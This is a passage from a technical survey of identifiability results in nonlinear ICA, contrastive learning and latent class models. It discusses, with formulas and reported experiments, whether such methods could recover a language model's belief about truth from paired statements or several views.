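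A weaker theorem covers these families. It needs only $n+1$ suitable values of $u$, so adding a third segment with variances $(1,1)$ to the example would be enough. But it guarantees recovery only of certain functions of the sources, in this example their squares, and only up to an unknown linear map. Linear ICA may remove the linear map, but the sign of each source is still missing. If $z_1$ were a model's leaning about a statement, positive for true and negative for false, we could learn from its square how strongly the model leans, but not whether it leans toward true or false.

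In simulations, Hyvärinen and colleagues mixed five artificial sources with a random three-layer network and recovered them from 65,536 data points about as well as time-contrastive learning did. The main theorem requires an invertible encoder, but they did not enforce this, and the results did not seem to suffer. They also applied linear ICA as a final step, which should be unnecessary under the main theorem.

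### InfoNCE and latent factors on a sphere

An auxiliary variable can also be another observation. In an earlier method, permutation-contrastive learning, the classifier receives either two neighbouring moments of a time series (a positive pair) or two moments paired at random (a negative pair). InfoNCE also uses positive and negative pairs, but it compares whole representations with a fixed similarity measure, usually the dot product, instead of learning a separate function for each factor. This changes both the assumptions and the result.

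Zimmermann and colleagues analyse the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right],$$

where $\tilde x$ is the positive partner of $x$, the $x_i^-$ are $M$ negatives, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the encoder assigns to the right partner.

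Their theorem assumes that the latent vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1 and that every point on it is equally likely. It also assumes that partners follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a Gaussian wrapped onto a sphere:

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z \cdot \tilde z}.$$

The partner's density is highest near $z$ and falls off equally in all directions. Partners tend to be closer to $z$ when the concentration $\kappa$ is larger. The mixing function has to be injective, meaning that different latent vectors never produce the same observation. It also has to be somewhat smooth, but can otherwise be anything.

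The proof follows the map $h = f \circ g$, which takes true latent vectors to recovered ones. First, let the number of negatives grow. The sum in the denominator then approaches $M$ times an average over the whole sphere. Because the latent vectors are uniform, this average gives all parts of the sphere the same weight. The fraction becomes, up to a constant, a probability density

$$q_h(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}.$$

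After subtracting $\log M$ and adding the logarithm of the sphere's area, the loss tends to the average cross-entropy between $p$ and $q_h$. Cross-entropy measures how badly one distribution predicts draws from another.

Second, cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal, and a flexible enough encoder can make them equal. Their exponents must then match. If the representations lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, this means

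$$h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z) = \tau\kappa\; z\cdot\tilde z \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } \tilde z,$$

so $h$ preserves dot products apart from a constant factor. In practice, the encoder can learn the right radius.

Third, any such map is linear. Let $e_1, \dots, e_N$ be perpendicular unit vectors in the latent space. Their images $h(e_i)$ are also perpendicular and all have the same length. For any point $z$, the dot products of $h(z)$ with these images determine $h(z)$, which gives $h(z) = \sum_i z_i\, h(e_i)$. So $h$ is a rotation or reflection followed by a constant scaling.

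The rotation remains undetermined because both assumed distributions, the uniform and the von Mises-Fisher, look the same after a rotation. Zimmermann and colleagues prove a second theorem for latent vectors that fill a convex region, such as a box, and for other measures of similarity. If the density of partners depends on the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, for example, it has corners that mark the axes. Only the order, signs and scale of the factors then remain unknown. The loss has to use the same measure of distance as the true pair distribution.

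### Recovery scores under the right and the wrong assumptions

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem on ten artificial factors mixed by a random network. To measure linear recovery, they predicted the true factors from the recovered ones by linear regression and reported the share of variance explained, $R^2$. With all assumptions met, $R^2$ was 99.4 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for a network trained with the true factors as labels. They then broke the assumptions by drawing the partners from a distribution with the wrong concentration or of the wrong type, and by drawing the latent vectors from normal and Laplace distributions instead of a uniform one. $R^2$ stayed above 98 percent in every case.

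These tests were fairly easy, because regression on the raw mixed observations already explained 62 to 68 percent of the variance. The robustness also has a limit, since the score dropped sharply when the latent vectors clustered more tightly than partners did. A random observation is then about as close as a true partner, so positive and negative pairs look alike.

Recovery of individual factors failed much more easily. Zimmermann and colleagues measured it by the mean correlation between each true factor and its best match in the representation. The score was 98.6 percent with a Laplace distribution for the partners and a matching loss, but 59.7 percent with a loss that assumed a normal distribution and left the representation unbounded. A normal distribution looks the same after a rotation, so that loss did not favor alignment with the true axes. Restricting the representation to a box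 raised the score to 99.8 percent, presumably because a box has axes of its own.

They also built 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered images of an object under a spotlight. Ten factors control each image, including the object's position, rotation and colour. Regression on the raw pixels explains only 5 percent of the variance in these factors, so the dataset is a harder test of unmixing. In the table, the first column shows how partners are chosen and the second shows the assumptions built into the encoder and the loss.

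| Partners | Assumed space and distribution | Linear recovery ($R^2$, %) | Single factors (mean correlation, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Box, normal | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Laplace | Box, normal | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Normal | Unbounded, normal | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Normal | Sphere, von Mises-Fisher | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| Image augmentations | Sphere, von Mises-Fisher | 45.5 | 46.3 |

The last row is closest to how people use contrastive learning in practice. It uses image augmentations, which are random changes, such as crops and colour shifts, to copies of the same image. Linear recovery there was less than half as good as in the first row. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that recovery works even under severe violations of the assumptions. Their results support this for several of the violations they tried, but not for the standard use of augmentations on their own images.

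Results on video frames also depended on the pair distribution. Zimmermann and colleagues took pedestrian outlines from driving videos and paired frames a fraction of a second apart. Between such frames, most factors barely change and a few change a lot, which fits a Laplace distribution better than a normal one. With an average gap of 0.05 seconds and an unbounded representation, the Laplace loss scored 77.1 percent on single factors, compared with 58.3 percent for the normal loss.

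Average scores like these can hide the loss of one factor. With ten equally weighted factors, losing one completely would lower the average $R^2$ by ten points. With a thousand, the drop would be a tenth of a point, which is easy to miss even if the lost factor is the model's belief about truth.

### Factors that vary by different amounts

In all the artificial pair distributions above, a single number sets how much every factor varies between partners. Real augmentations change different factors by different amounts. A crop that keeps a few pixels changes some factors drastically, blurring changes sharpness moderately, and neither is supposed to change what the object is. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) argue in their paper *InfoNCE* that this mismatch helps explain why contrastive learning loses information in practice despite the theorems.

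They replace the von Mises-Fisher distribution with

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) \propto e^{-(\tilde z - z)^\top \Lambda (\tilde z - z)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive entry per factor. A large entry means that the factor hardly changes between partners. If all the entries are equal, this is the von Mises-Fisher distribution again. Their loss, AnInfoNCE (short for anisotropic InfoNCE), replaces the dot product with a weighted distance and learns the weights along with the encoder.

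The theorem for this loss leaves less ambiguity than the original one. Rotations can mix only factors with the same entry in $\Lambda$, so if every factor varies by a different amount, each can be recovered separately, up to sign and order. The learned weights also help identify which factor is which. If truth varied less between partners than anything else the model represents, it would be the coordinate with the largest weight. We could then pick it out of a hundred candidates, but only if we already knew how its variation compared with that of everything else the model represents.

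Rusak and colleagues compared AnInfoNCE with plain InfoNCE in experiments with artificial data. When five factors varied more than the other five, AnInfoNCE recovered both groups, but plain InfoNCE recovered almost nothing of the more variable group, with an $R^2$ near zero. When ten factors behind images of handwritten digits each varied by a different amount, AnInfoNCE scored 99.7 percent and plain InfoNCE 77.4 percent. So the robustness that Zimmermann and colleagues found doesn't extend to factors that vary unequally.

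The true factors behind ordinary photographs are unknown, so Rusak and colleagues instead tested how well a linear classifier could tell from the representation which augmentations an image had undergone. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, AnInfoNCE raised average accuracy on this test from 57.7 to 80.5 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent, but accuracy at naming the object fell from 90.9 to 88.4 percent. On the larger ImageNet, the average rose from 74.4 to 79.3 percent, while object accuracy fell from 68.2 to 59.0 percent.

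They used another set of rendered images to trace this trade-off to the augmentations. When they made partners by changing the latent factors directly, both losses allowed perfect classification of the object, but AnInfoNCE recovered the factors far better, with a nonlinear $R^2$ of 0.94 compared with 0.24 for the other loss. With the usual combination of augmentations, AnInfoNCE still recovered the factors better, but its classification accuracy was 84 percent compared with 100 percent. With a single type of augmentation, the trade-off disappeared, although accuracy was mostly low for both losses.

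High accuracy on a downstream task is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has recovered the latent factors. Encoders trained with plain InfoNCE classified objects well but discarded much of the other information, and losing information that a task doesn't need can make a representation better for that task. Similarly, if an encoder trained on text sorted statements accurately by topic, that would be little evidence that it had kept the model's belief about whether they are true.

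Rusak and colleagues also looked at how augmentations distribute pairs. They trained a separate network on augmented digits and plotted where each digit's partner fell in the network's latent space. The distribution wasn't Gaussian, and it had two peaks along some factors. They know of no identifiability theory that covers this case.

### How much data recovery needs

All of these theorems assume unlimited data and an encoder that can represent any function. For generalized contrastive learning, Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gave the first bound without these assumptions. They measure error by the second derivatives $\partial^2 v_i / \partial y_j \partial y_k$ from the earlier proof, which are zero when the factors are separate. Leaving out constants, they show that with probability at least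 $1-\delta$ the expected squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{n\,(1+e^{\alpha})}{e^{\alpha/2}\,\sigma_*^2}\left(\mathcal{R}_N + \nu + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, and $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how easily the network could fit noise. $\nu$ is the error that even the best network of the chosen size would make, and $\alpha$ bounds the size of the classifier's score. A bigger network lowers $\nu$ but raises $\mathcal{R}_N$.

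$\sigma_*$ measures how strongly the assumption of variability holds. It is the smallest singular value of the matrix of equations in the proof, and it is close to zero when the values of $u$ have nearly the same effects. Halving $\sigma_*$ quadruples the bound, so a collection of websites that barely differ might satisfy the assumption and still require an enormous amount of data.

The bound shrinks slowly as $N$ grows, because $\mathcal{R}_N$ falls with the square root of $N$ and the whole expression falls with the fourth root. Halving it takes 16 times as much data, even if $\nu$ is zero. The bound can also be huge because it contains an exponential in $\alpha$, and with scores as large as 20, the factor that contains $\alpha$ is about 22,000. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a sample size.

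The error measure also has a gap. Lyu and Fu state that if all these second derivatives are zero, each true factor depends on only one output. But $v_1 = y_1 + y_2$ depends on two outputs and also has zero second derivatives. To rule out such cases, the products of first derivatives must be zero too. These products are unknowns in the same system of equations, so the argument can probably be extended to them.

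Their simulations used two factors, five time frames, and 5,000 or 10,000 samples. Recovery improved as they widened the network from 4 to 64 units per layer, and eventually got worse as they widened it further, up to 512. Accuracy also peaked at a moderate width when the task was to tell from recordings of brain activity whether a person's eyes were open. Both results fit the trade-off in the bound.

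A newer preprint has a much simpler formula. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims that the number of samples required is of order

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \Delta},$$

and that no method can do better by more than a constant. In this formula $d$ is the number of factors, $\epsilon$ is one minus the mean correlation with the true factors, and $\Delta$ is the smallest divergence between the latent distributions for any two values of $u$.

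Both the theory and the simulations give good reason not to rely on this result. $\Delta$ is positive whenever the distributions differ, so it is positive for the segments with variances $(1,4)$ and $(2,8)$, even though no amount of data separates the sources there. The argument that no method can do better uses problems that differ only in the signs of certain means, but the error measure ignores sign. The formula also predicts that error falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size, but error hardly fell in the main experiments. Even when training started near the true solution, a twentyfold increase in data lowered the error only from 0.58 to 0.51, where the formula predicts about 0.13. In one experiment, 5,000 samples are reported to be enough for an error of 0.10 with ten factors, but in another with the same settings the reported errors are between 0.53 and 0.65.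 Jiang attributes the failure to imperfect optimisation and regards the theory as confirmed. Imperfect optimisation may well be part of the problem, but better optimisation would not separate the sources in the two segments above.

### Two-valued truth and unknown pair distributions

One reason truth fits these theorems badly is that they assume continuous latent factors. The proof for generalized contrastive learning differentiates with respect to the latent factors, which is impossible for a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1. The InfoNCE proof requires the latent vectors to cover a whole sphere or a convex region. The mismatch is smaller if belief is a matter of degree, but a model that is confident about most statements would still have beliefs clustered near 0 and 1, far from a uniform distribution.

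A two-valued variable like truth also resembles the factors that the main theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues excludes. Changing the source of the statements can change only the proportion that are true. The auxiliary variable therefore affects the distribution of truth through a single number, as it did for Gaussians with changing variances. By analogy with the weaker theorem, we might at best recover truth as part of an unknown linear mixture.

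However, the fact that truth has only two values doesn't by itself prevent contrastive learning from finding it. The proof by Rusak and colleagues uses the fact that a contrastive loss is lowest when the similarity of two observations matches the logarithm of a ratio, which is how likely the second is as a partner of the first divided by how likely it is as a negative. Suppose half of all statements are true, and partners have the same truth value 90 percent of the time but nothing else in common. The ratio is then 1.8 for two statements that agree in truth value and 0.2 for two that don't. An encoder can match the logarithms of these ratios only by separating true statements from false ones, so it recovers truth up to a label swap. If partners agreed only half of the time, both ratios would be 1 and the encoder would learn nothing about truth.

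If partners in real text shared a truth value more often than chance, they would also share many other properties, such as topic, author and style. Each of these adds its own term to the logarithm of the ratio if they vary independently of truth. The encoder then has to represent all of them, and the loss doesn't indicate which term corresponds to truth.

Second, the similarity measure has to suit the pair distribution. Generalized contrastive learning partly avoids this requirement by learning the functions $\psi_i$ from the data, but it needs conditional independence instead. With InfoNCE, an unsuitable similarity measure can remove the factor one is looking for. Suppose each positive pair consists of a statement and its negation. The ideal similarity would be higher for opposite truth values than for equal ones. A dot product between representations of equal length can't do this, since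 it is highest when the two representations are identical. The encoder does best by giving a statement and its negation the same representation, which then no longer encodes truth value.

A different similarity measure could avoid this failure, but choosing one requires knowing how truth varies between partners. Zimmermann and colleagues could tell that the Laplace loss did better on the pedestrian outlines by comparing the results with the true factors. That comparison is impossible for statements that nobody can check.

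## Separating what paired observations share from what varies

The InfoNCE theorems above allow every latent factor to vary between the two members of a positive pair, but people who build pairs usually want some factors to stay the same. A crop should preserve the object in a photograph, and a paraphrase should preserve the claim. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that contrastive learning can recover the factors that stay the same. It recovers them only as a block, but they don't have to be independent.

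### The content-style theorem

Von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the latent vector into content $c$, which is always the same in both members of a pair, and style $s$, which may differ. Their model draws $c$ and $s$ from a joint density and produces an observation $x = g(c, s)$. It then resamples a random subset of the style factors, whose new values may depend on the old ones, and applies the same mixing function $g$ to produce the partner, $\tilde x = g(c, \tilde s)$.

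The mixing function must be smooth and have a smooth inverse. The joint density must be smooth and positive almost everywhere, but style may depend on content, and factors within each block may depend on each other. For example, whether an animal is a fox or a frog affects its likely colour, but recolouring a picture of a fox doesn't change which animal it shows.

Every style factor must also belong to some subset that changes with positive probability, and the new values of that subset must be able to fall anywhere in a small region around the old ones. A factor doesn't have to change every time, or on its own. The condition rules out cases where two style factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ always move by the same amount, because their difference would never change and an encoder could keep it as if it were content.

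If all these assumptions hold, the content is block-identifiable, meaning the encoder's output is $h(c)$ for some invertible $h$. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* instead recovers every factor separately from two views, but it requires the factors to be independent and noise to affect each factor separately in at least one view.

### Why alignment needs entropy

The most practical version of the theorem concerns an encoder $f$ with as many outputs as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

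$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert^2 \;-\; H(f(x)),$$

where $H$ is the differential entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs spread over the available space. The first term, alignment, penalises any difference between the representations of two partners, so it pushes the encoder to ignore style. On its own it would allow collapse.

The entropy term makes the encoder keep all of the content. The entropy of the encoder's outputs is at most 0, which only a uniform distribution reaches. An encoder that used only half the range of one output would have an entropy of at most $-\log 2$, or about $-0.69$. A constant encoder has an entropy of minus infinity. So does an encoder whose two outputs are both copies of $c_1$, because its outputs all lie on a line. To spread its outputs over the whole square, the encoder has to encode $c_2$ as well.

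The proof first shows that the loss can reach zero. It applies the Darmois construction to the true content, replacing each factor by its percentile given the earlier ones. The result is uniform, and it is the same for both partners because it depends only on content. This construction produced wrong answers for independent components, but it is harmless here because the theorem identifies content only up to an invertible function. Any encoder that minimises the loss must therefore also have perfectly aligned, uniform outputs.

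Next, suppose that such an encoder depended on some style factor $s_l$. Then there would be a point where a small change in $s_l$ changes the output. Because all the functions are smooth, this would also be true in a small region around that point. By the condition on style changes, $s_l$ has a positive probability of moving within that region while any other style factors move too little to cancel the effect. The partners' outputs would then differ with positive probability, which contradicts perfect alignment. So the output depends only on content.

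Finally, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a result of Zimmermann and colleagues to show that a smooth map from the content density to a uniform one must be invertible. Another version of their theorem needs only alignment, but it assumes an invertible encoder, which can't collapse. The version with entropy is closer to practice, since InfoNCE with many negatives also combines alignment and entropy.

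### Simulations and rendered images

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on five content and five style factors, mixed by a random network. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE and used nonlinear regression to predict the true factors from its output. The $R^2$ for content was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four settings. The $R^2$ for style was at most 0.07 when all factors were independent, 0.37 when factors within each block were correlated, and 0.80 when style also depended on content.

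The score of 0.80 is compatible with the theorem, since style that depends on content can be predicted from content alone. Similarly, if false statements were concentrated in a few topics, a representation of topic alone would predict truth. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the 0.37 instead to spare capacity. Correlated content takes fewer than five outputs to represent, and the encoder used the rest for style because that raised entropy. Encoders with more outputs than content factors also picked up style, and encoders with too few learned a lower-dimensional mixture of the content, but in practice nobody knows the right number of outputs.

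Von Kügelgen and colleagues then built Causal3DIdent, which extends the 3DIdent images from one kind of object to seven. An object's position, rotation and colour depend on its class, and some of these properties also depend on its surroundings. For instance, hares tend to match the colours around them. The researchers made each image's partner either by changing latent factors directly or by ordinary image augmentation. In the table, the score for object class is classification accuracy, where guessing gives about 0.14, and the other scores are $R^2$.

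| How partners differ | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour factors changed directly | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Position factors changed directly | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Large crop | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Small crop | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crop and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

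None of these changes alters the object's class, so class should score 1.00 in every row. It did when von Kügelgen and colleagues changed the latent factors directly, but with small crops alone it scored no better than guessing. They suggest that augmentation introduces variation absent from the original images, which gives the encoder other invariants to use instead of class. With small crops, background colour was apparently enough to match each image to its partner.

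Adding colour distortion removed that shortcut, and accuracy on class rose to 1.00. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that class is then the only content variable. But the spotlight's position, which is independent of class in this dataset, still scored 0.93, so the encoder had retained more than class. This may be because its eight outputs gave it spare capacity.

Encoders can also lose content. When only the colour factors changed, one coordinate of the object's position scored 0.88 in an earlier layer but 0.15 in the encoder's output, even though it never differed between partners. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the encoder had so few negatives that it could find the right partner without that coordinate.

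### Intersecting the blocks from several views

Whether a factor counts as content depends on the pairs. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) extend the theorem to any number of views, each with its own mixing function and its own subset of the factors. They compare the views to medical tests, where an X-ray shows a broken bone and a blood sample shows an infection, but each reveals only part of the patient's condition. For any set of views, alignment and entropy together recover the block of factors that affect every view in the set.

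Their main example has six factors and four views. Each view depends on five factors. The first lacks $z_6$, the second $z_4$, the third $z_5$ and the fourth $z_3$. The first two views share $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and $z_5$, while the first and third share $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and $z_4$. Treating these two blocks as a pair of views gives their intersection, $z_1, z_2$ and $z_3$. All four views share only $z_1$ and $z_2$, and no intersection can separate these two factors because both affect every view.

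Subtracting one block from another requires an independence assumption that intersecting them doesn't. Yao and colleagues have to assume that $z_3$ is independent of $z_1$ and $z_2$ to isolate it by removing them from the block of three. For two-valued variables, independence isn't enough. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent fair coin tosses, and we have recovered $a$ and also the block that contains both. Whether the two tosses match is also a 50/50 variable independent of $a$, so we can't use independence to distinguish it from $b$. Yao and colleagues prove their theorems only for continuous factors, and they list discrete variables as a gap between their theory and practice.

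In a simulation of the example with independent factors, $R^2$ was close to 1 for the shared factors and close to 0 for the rest. On two sets of object images, the method scored 0.42 and 0.30 on a measure of how well it separated individual factors, where 1 is perfect. These scores were clearly better than an earlier method's 0.11 and 0.09, but still far from full separation.

Rusak and colleagues prove that training one encoder on pairs from several augmentation schemes can strengthen the identifiability guarantee if each scheme changes the factors by different amounts. In the best case, individual factors can be identified. They doubt, though, that anyone can design such schemes in practice.

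### Four ways to pair statements

We can apply these theorems to a language model by analogy, treating the activations for two statements as a pair of observations. This application is not itself a published theorem. The theorems cover continuous factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues believe that their results hold more broadly, but they don't prove it. The table compares four ways to build the pairs.

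| Pair | Shared | Varies | Where truth ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its paraphrase | The whole claim | Wording | In the shared block, with everything else about the claim |
| A statement and its negation | The question at issue | Truth value and wording | In the varying block |
| Two statements by one author | Truthfulness, manner and often topic | The claim | Shared only in part, because authors make mistakes |
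| Two statements that agree in truth value and nothing else | Truth value | Everything else | Alone in the shared block |

EleutherAI, a research group, has trained truth probes on paraphrases, treating them as data augmentation that changes a statement's wording but keeps its truth value. Paraphrases do keep the truth value, but they also keep the topic, the people and places involved, and whether most readers would agree. An ideal encoder trained on such pairs would recover the whole claim. A probe with only one output has too little capacity for that, so we should expect it to learn some one-dimensional function of the claim, as the encoders with too few outputs did. Training on paraphrases alone doesn't favour truth over the other candidates, but EleutherAI's method also rewards consistency under negation.

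A model may also accept one wording of a claim and reject another, in which case the paraphrases don't share a belief even though they share a truth value. And training with a finite set of negatives may do little to make the encoder represent truth. It can easily pick out the paraphrase of a sentence about volcanoes from a hundred sentences on other subjects by subject alone. Negatives on the same subject would make this harder.

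**Negations.** As in the earlier InfoNCE example, an encoder trained to align statements with their negations has to discard truth. CCS instead trains a probe to give them opposite outputs, so it looks for something in the varying block. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) gives identifiability guarantees for concepts that change between paired texts, assuming each pair changes only a few of them. This should work best when different pairs change different concepts. Negation is a difficult case because it always flips a statement's truth value and its polarity (whether it is affirmative or negative) together.

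These joint flips also violate the condition on style changes, just as two style factors do when they always move by the same amount. One combination of truth and polarity stays the same within each pair, namely whether the affirmative version is true, so it belongs to the shared block. For both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", the affirmative version is "Paris is in France", which is true. A researcher who wrote the negations knows each statement's polarity and could use it to work out the statement's truth value from this shared property. But the shared block also contains everything else about the question, which is the same problem that arises with paraphrases.

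Two statements by the same author usually make different claims, so an encoder can't match them by claim. They share the author's way of writing, often the topic, and to some extent truth, because some authors are more reliable than others. But the theorem requires content to be exactly the same in every pair. If half of all authors are right 95 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent, the truth values of two statements by the same author have a correlation of only about 0.18. The theorem treats any factor that sometimes changes within a pair as style, so perfect alignment would remove truth.

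Choosing negatives carefully could at least reduce the problems caused by manner and topic. Rusak and colleagues show that when negatives also resemble the original observation, a factor matters to the extent that it agrees more closely in positive pairs than in negative ones. If the negatives came from other authors who write about the same topic in the same manner, the encoder would gain little by representing topic or manner. It could still use anything else that distinguishes the authors, such as their political views.

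Researchers can design paraphrases, but they find author pairs in existing text. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a survey, stresses that for found pairs the conditions of such theorems are hypotheses that need a separate argument in each case. The problem is harder when there are no pairs, only two unmatched collections such as encyclopedia entries and forum posts. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) notes that finding a representation with the same distribution in both collections doesn't identify the content without further assumptions.

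**Statements that share only truth.** If two partners always had the same truth value and were otherwise unrelated, the shared block would contain only truth, which would identify it up to a label swap. But someone would have to know which statements are true to pair each one with a random statement of the same truth value. The pairs would be almost as informative as labels. For 100 statements, 98 pairs can be enough to link all the true statements into one group and all the false ones into another. If true statements tend to occur together in text, pairs that agree in truth value more often than chance might be available without labels, but they wouldn't meet the theorem's requirement of exact sharing.

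### Truth as a function of the claim

Once the facts are fixed, the truth value of a statement is a function of what it claims. If $q$ is the claim, then $t = \varphi(q)$, where the facts determine $\varphi$. Truth is therefore not a separate factor that a better method could isolate from the others in the block that paraphrases recover. The same holds for a given model's belief, as long as the wording doesn't affect it, except that $\varphi$ then depends on what the model has learned.

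Under the content-style theorem, $t$ can't be a separate factor in the block alongside $q$, because the theorem requires a positive density for almost all combinations of factors, and "Paris is in France" never occurs with the value "false".

Recovering the block gives $h(q)$ for an unknown invertible $h$. Someone who knew both $h$ and $\varphi$ could compute the truth value from it, but the block also determines every other function of the claim. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the function that corresponds to truth.

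This changes if the facts vary, because truth then no longer depends on the sentence alone. For example, "the door is locked" is true in one version of a story and false in another where the door is open. But whoever wrote the stories knows the right answers, and people mostly need an unsupervised method for statements about facts that stay the same from one text to the next.

Another way to choose between functions of the claim is to combine two pair designs. Suppose every author either always tells the truth or always lies, and we know who wrote each statement but not who the liars are. We look for a function that depends only on the claim, as paraphrase pairs require, and has the same value for all statements by one author. If two truthful authors make the same claim, the function must have the same value for everything either of them writes. If chains of such overlaps connect all the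 truthful authors, every true claim they make gets the same value. The same goes for the liars and their false claims. The only non-constant functions left are truth and its label swap, and we need no labeled statements to find them. In the terms of Yao and colleagues, truth is the intersection of the two shared blocks.

A single mistake can break this argument. If a truthful author makes a false claim that a liar has also made, that claim links the true claims to the false ones, and only constant functions meet both requirements. All real authors make mistakes, so a method that learns about truth from their statements has to work with truth values that agree more often than chance, but not always.

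## Identifying a two-valued variable from several views or sources

Latent class models assume that every item belongs to one of a few hidden classes, and they can learn from several observed features that each give imperfect evidence about the class. They fit a two-valued truth variable better than the theorems about continuous factors do. Here the hidden class is whether a statement is true, and the features, or views, could be the votes of several raters or the outputs of several probes. The central assumption is that the views are independent given truth, which means that among true statements, one view gives no information about another, and the same holds among false statements.

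### Three imperfect votes

Suppose that half the statements in a set are true, and write $t = 1$ for a true statement and $t = -1$ for a false one. Three raters cast votes $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ in the same code. Rater $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, whether the statement is true or false. The average of $v_i t$ is then $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. Nobody can compute this average without knowing $t$. But anyone can compute the average product of two votes, and if the votes are independent given truth,

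$$E[v_i v_j] = (c_i t)(c_j t) = c_i c_j,$$

because $t^2 = 1$.

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of $c_i$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Someone who sees only the products can work backwards:

$$c_1^2 = \frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64 .$$

So $c_1$ is either 0.8 or $-0.8$. Taking 0.8 gives the correct accuracies for the three raters, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while $-0.8$ gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The second solution corresponds to swapping the labels "true" and "false", since a rater who matches the original labels 90 percent of the time matches the swapped ones 10 percent of the time. Assuming that the raters do better than chance rules out this solution.

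Two raters supply only one product, and 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.74 and 1 as well as it fits 0.9 and 0.8.

The three products determine the raters' accuracies, but not whether each statement is true. If rater 1 votes "true" and the other two vote "false", the statement has a 49 percent probability of being true, and no amount of data about other statements changes that.

Neither balanced classes nor symmetric errors are necessary. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977. For each view, write a table with one row per class, where each row lists the probabilities of the view's possible values. The Kruskal rank of the table is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent. With $r$ classes and three views, the model is identifiable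 up to a label swap if

$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2 .$$

For two classes, the sum must be at least 6 and each rank is at most 2, so all three ranks must equal 2. This means each view must have a different distribution for true statements than for false ones. The theorem's only other condition is that the views are conditionally independent. Allman and colleagues extend the result to continuous measurements, such as probe outputs, by dividing their range into intervals.

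They also assume that the number of classes is known. If the views depend on both truth and length, there are four classes, and more classes generally need more views. With $r$ classes, $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil + 1$ two-valued views are enough, except for a negligible set of parameter values. That is five views for four classes and 21 for a thousand. Having more free proportions than unknowns does not guarantee identifiability. With three classes and four two-valued views, there are 15 free proportions and 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many parameter settings give the same data.

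### Raters without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) uses a latent class model to estimate how often raters err when nobody knows the right answers. In one of its datasets, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at each patient's true category. It estimates how often each rater disagrees with the guesses, then revises the guesses by giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for fitting the model, reports that astronomers later used it to classify images.

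A medical example shows what such estimates add and where they become doubtful. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had independently judged whether each X-ray showed thickening of the lining around the lungs. The table compares the model's estimates with estimates that treat the majority opinion as correct.

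| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, latent class model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed cases, latent class model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Missed cases, majority taken as correct | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

Judging the readers against the majority vote makes each of them look better at finding cases, partly because each reader's own vote counts toward the majority. Under the latent class model, reader 2 is the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the data would also fit if readers 1 and 3 made the same mistakes.

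We can't tell from the X-rays which explanation is right. The model has two unknown error rates per rater and an unknown proportion of positive cases, so with $R$ raters it has $2R + 1$ unknowns. The votes supply $2^R - 1$ free proportions. For three raters both numbers are 7, so no free proportions are left to test whether the errors are independent.

### Errors that the views share

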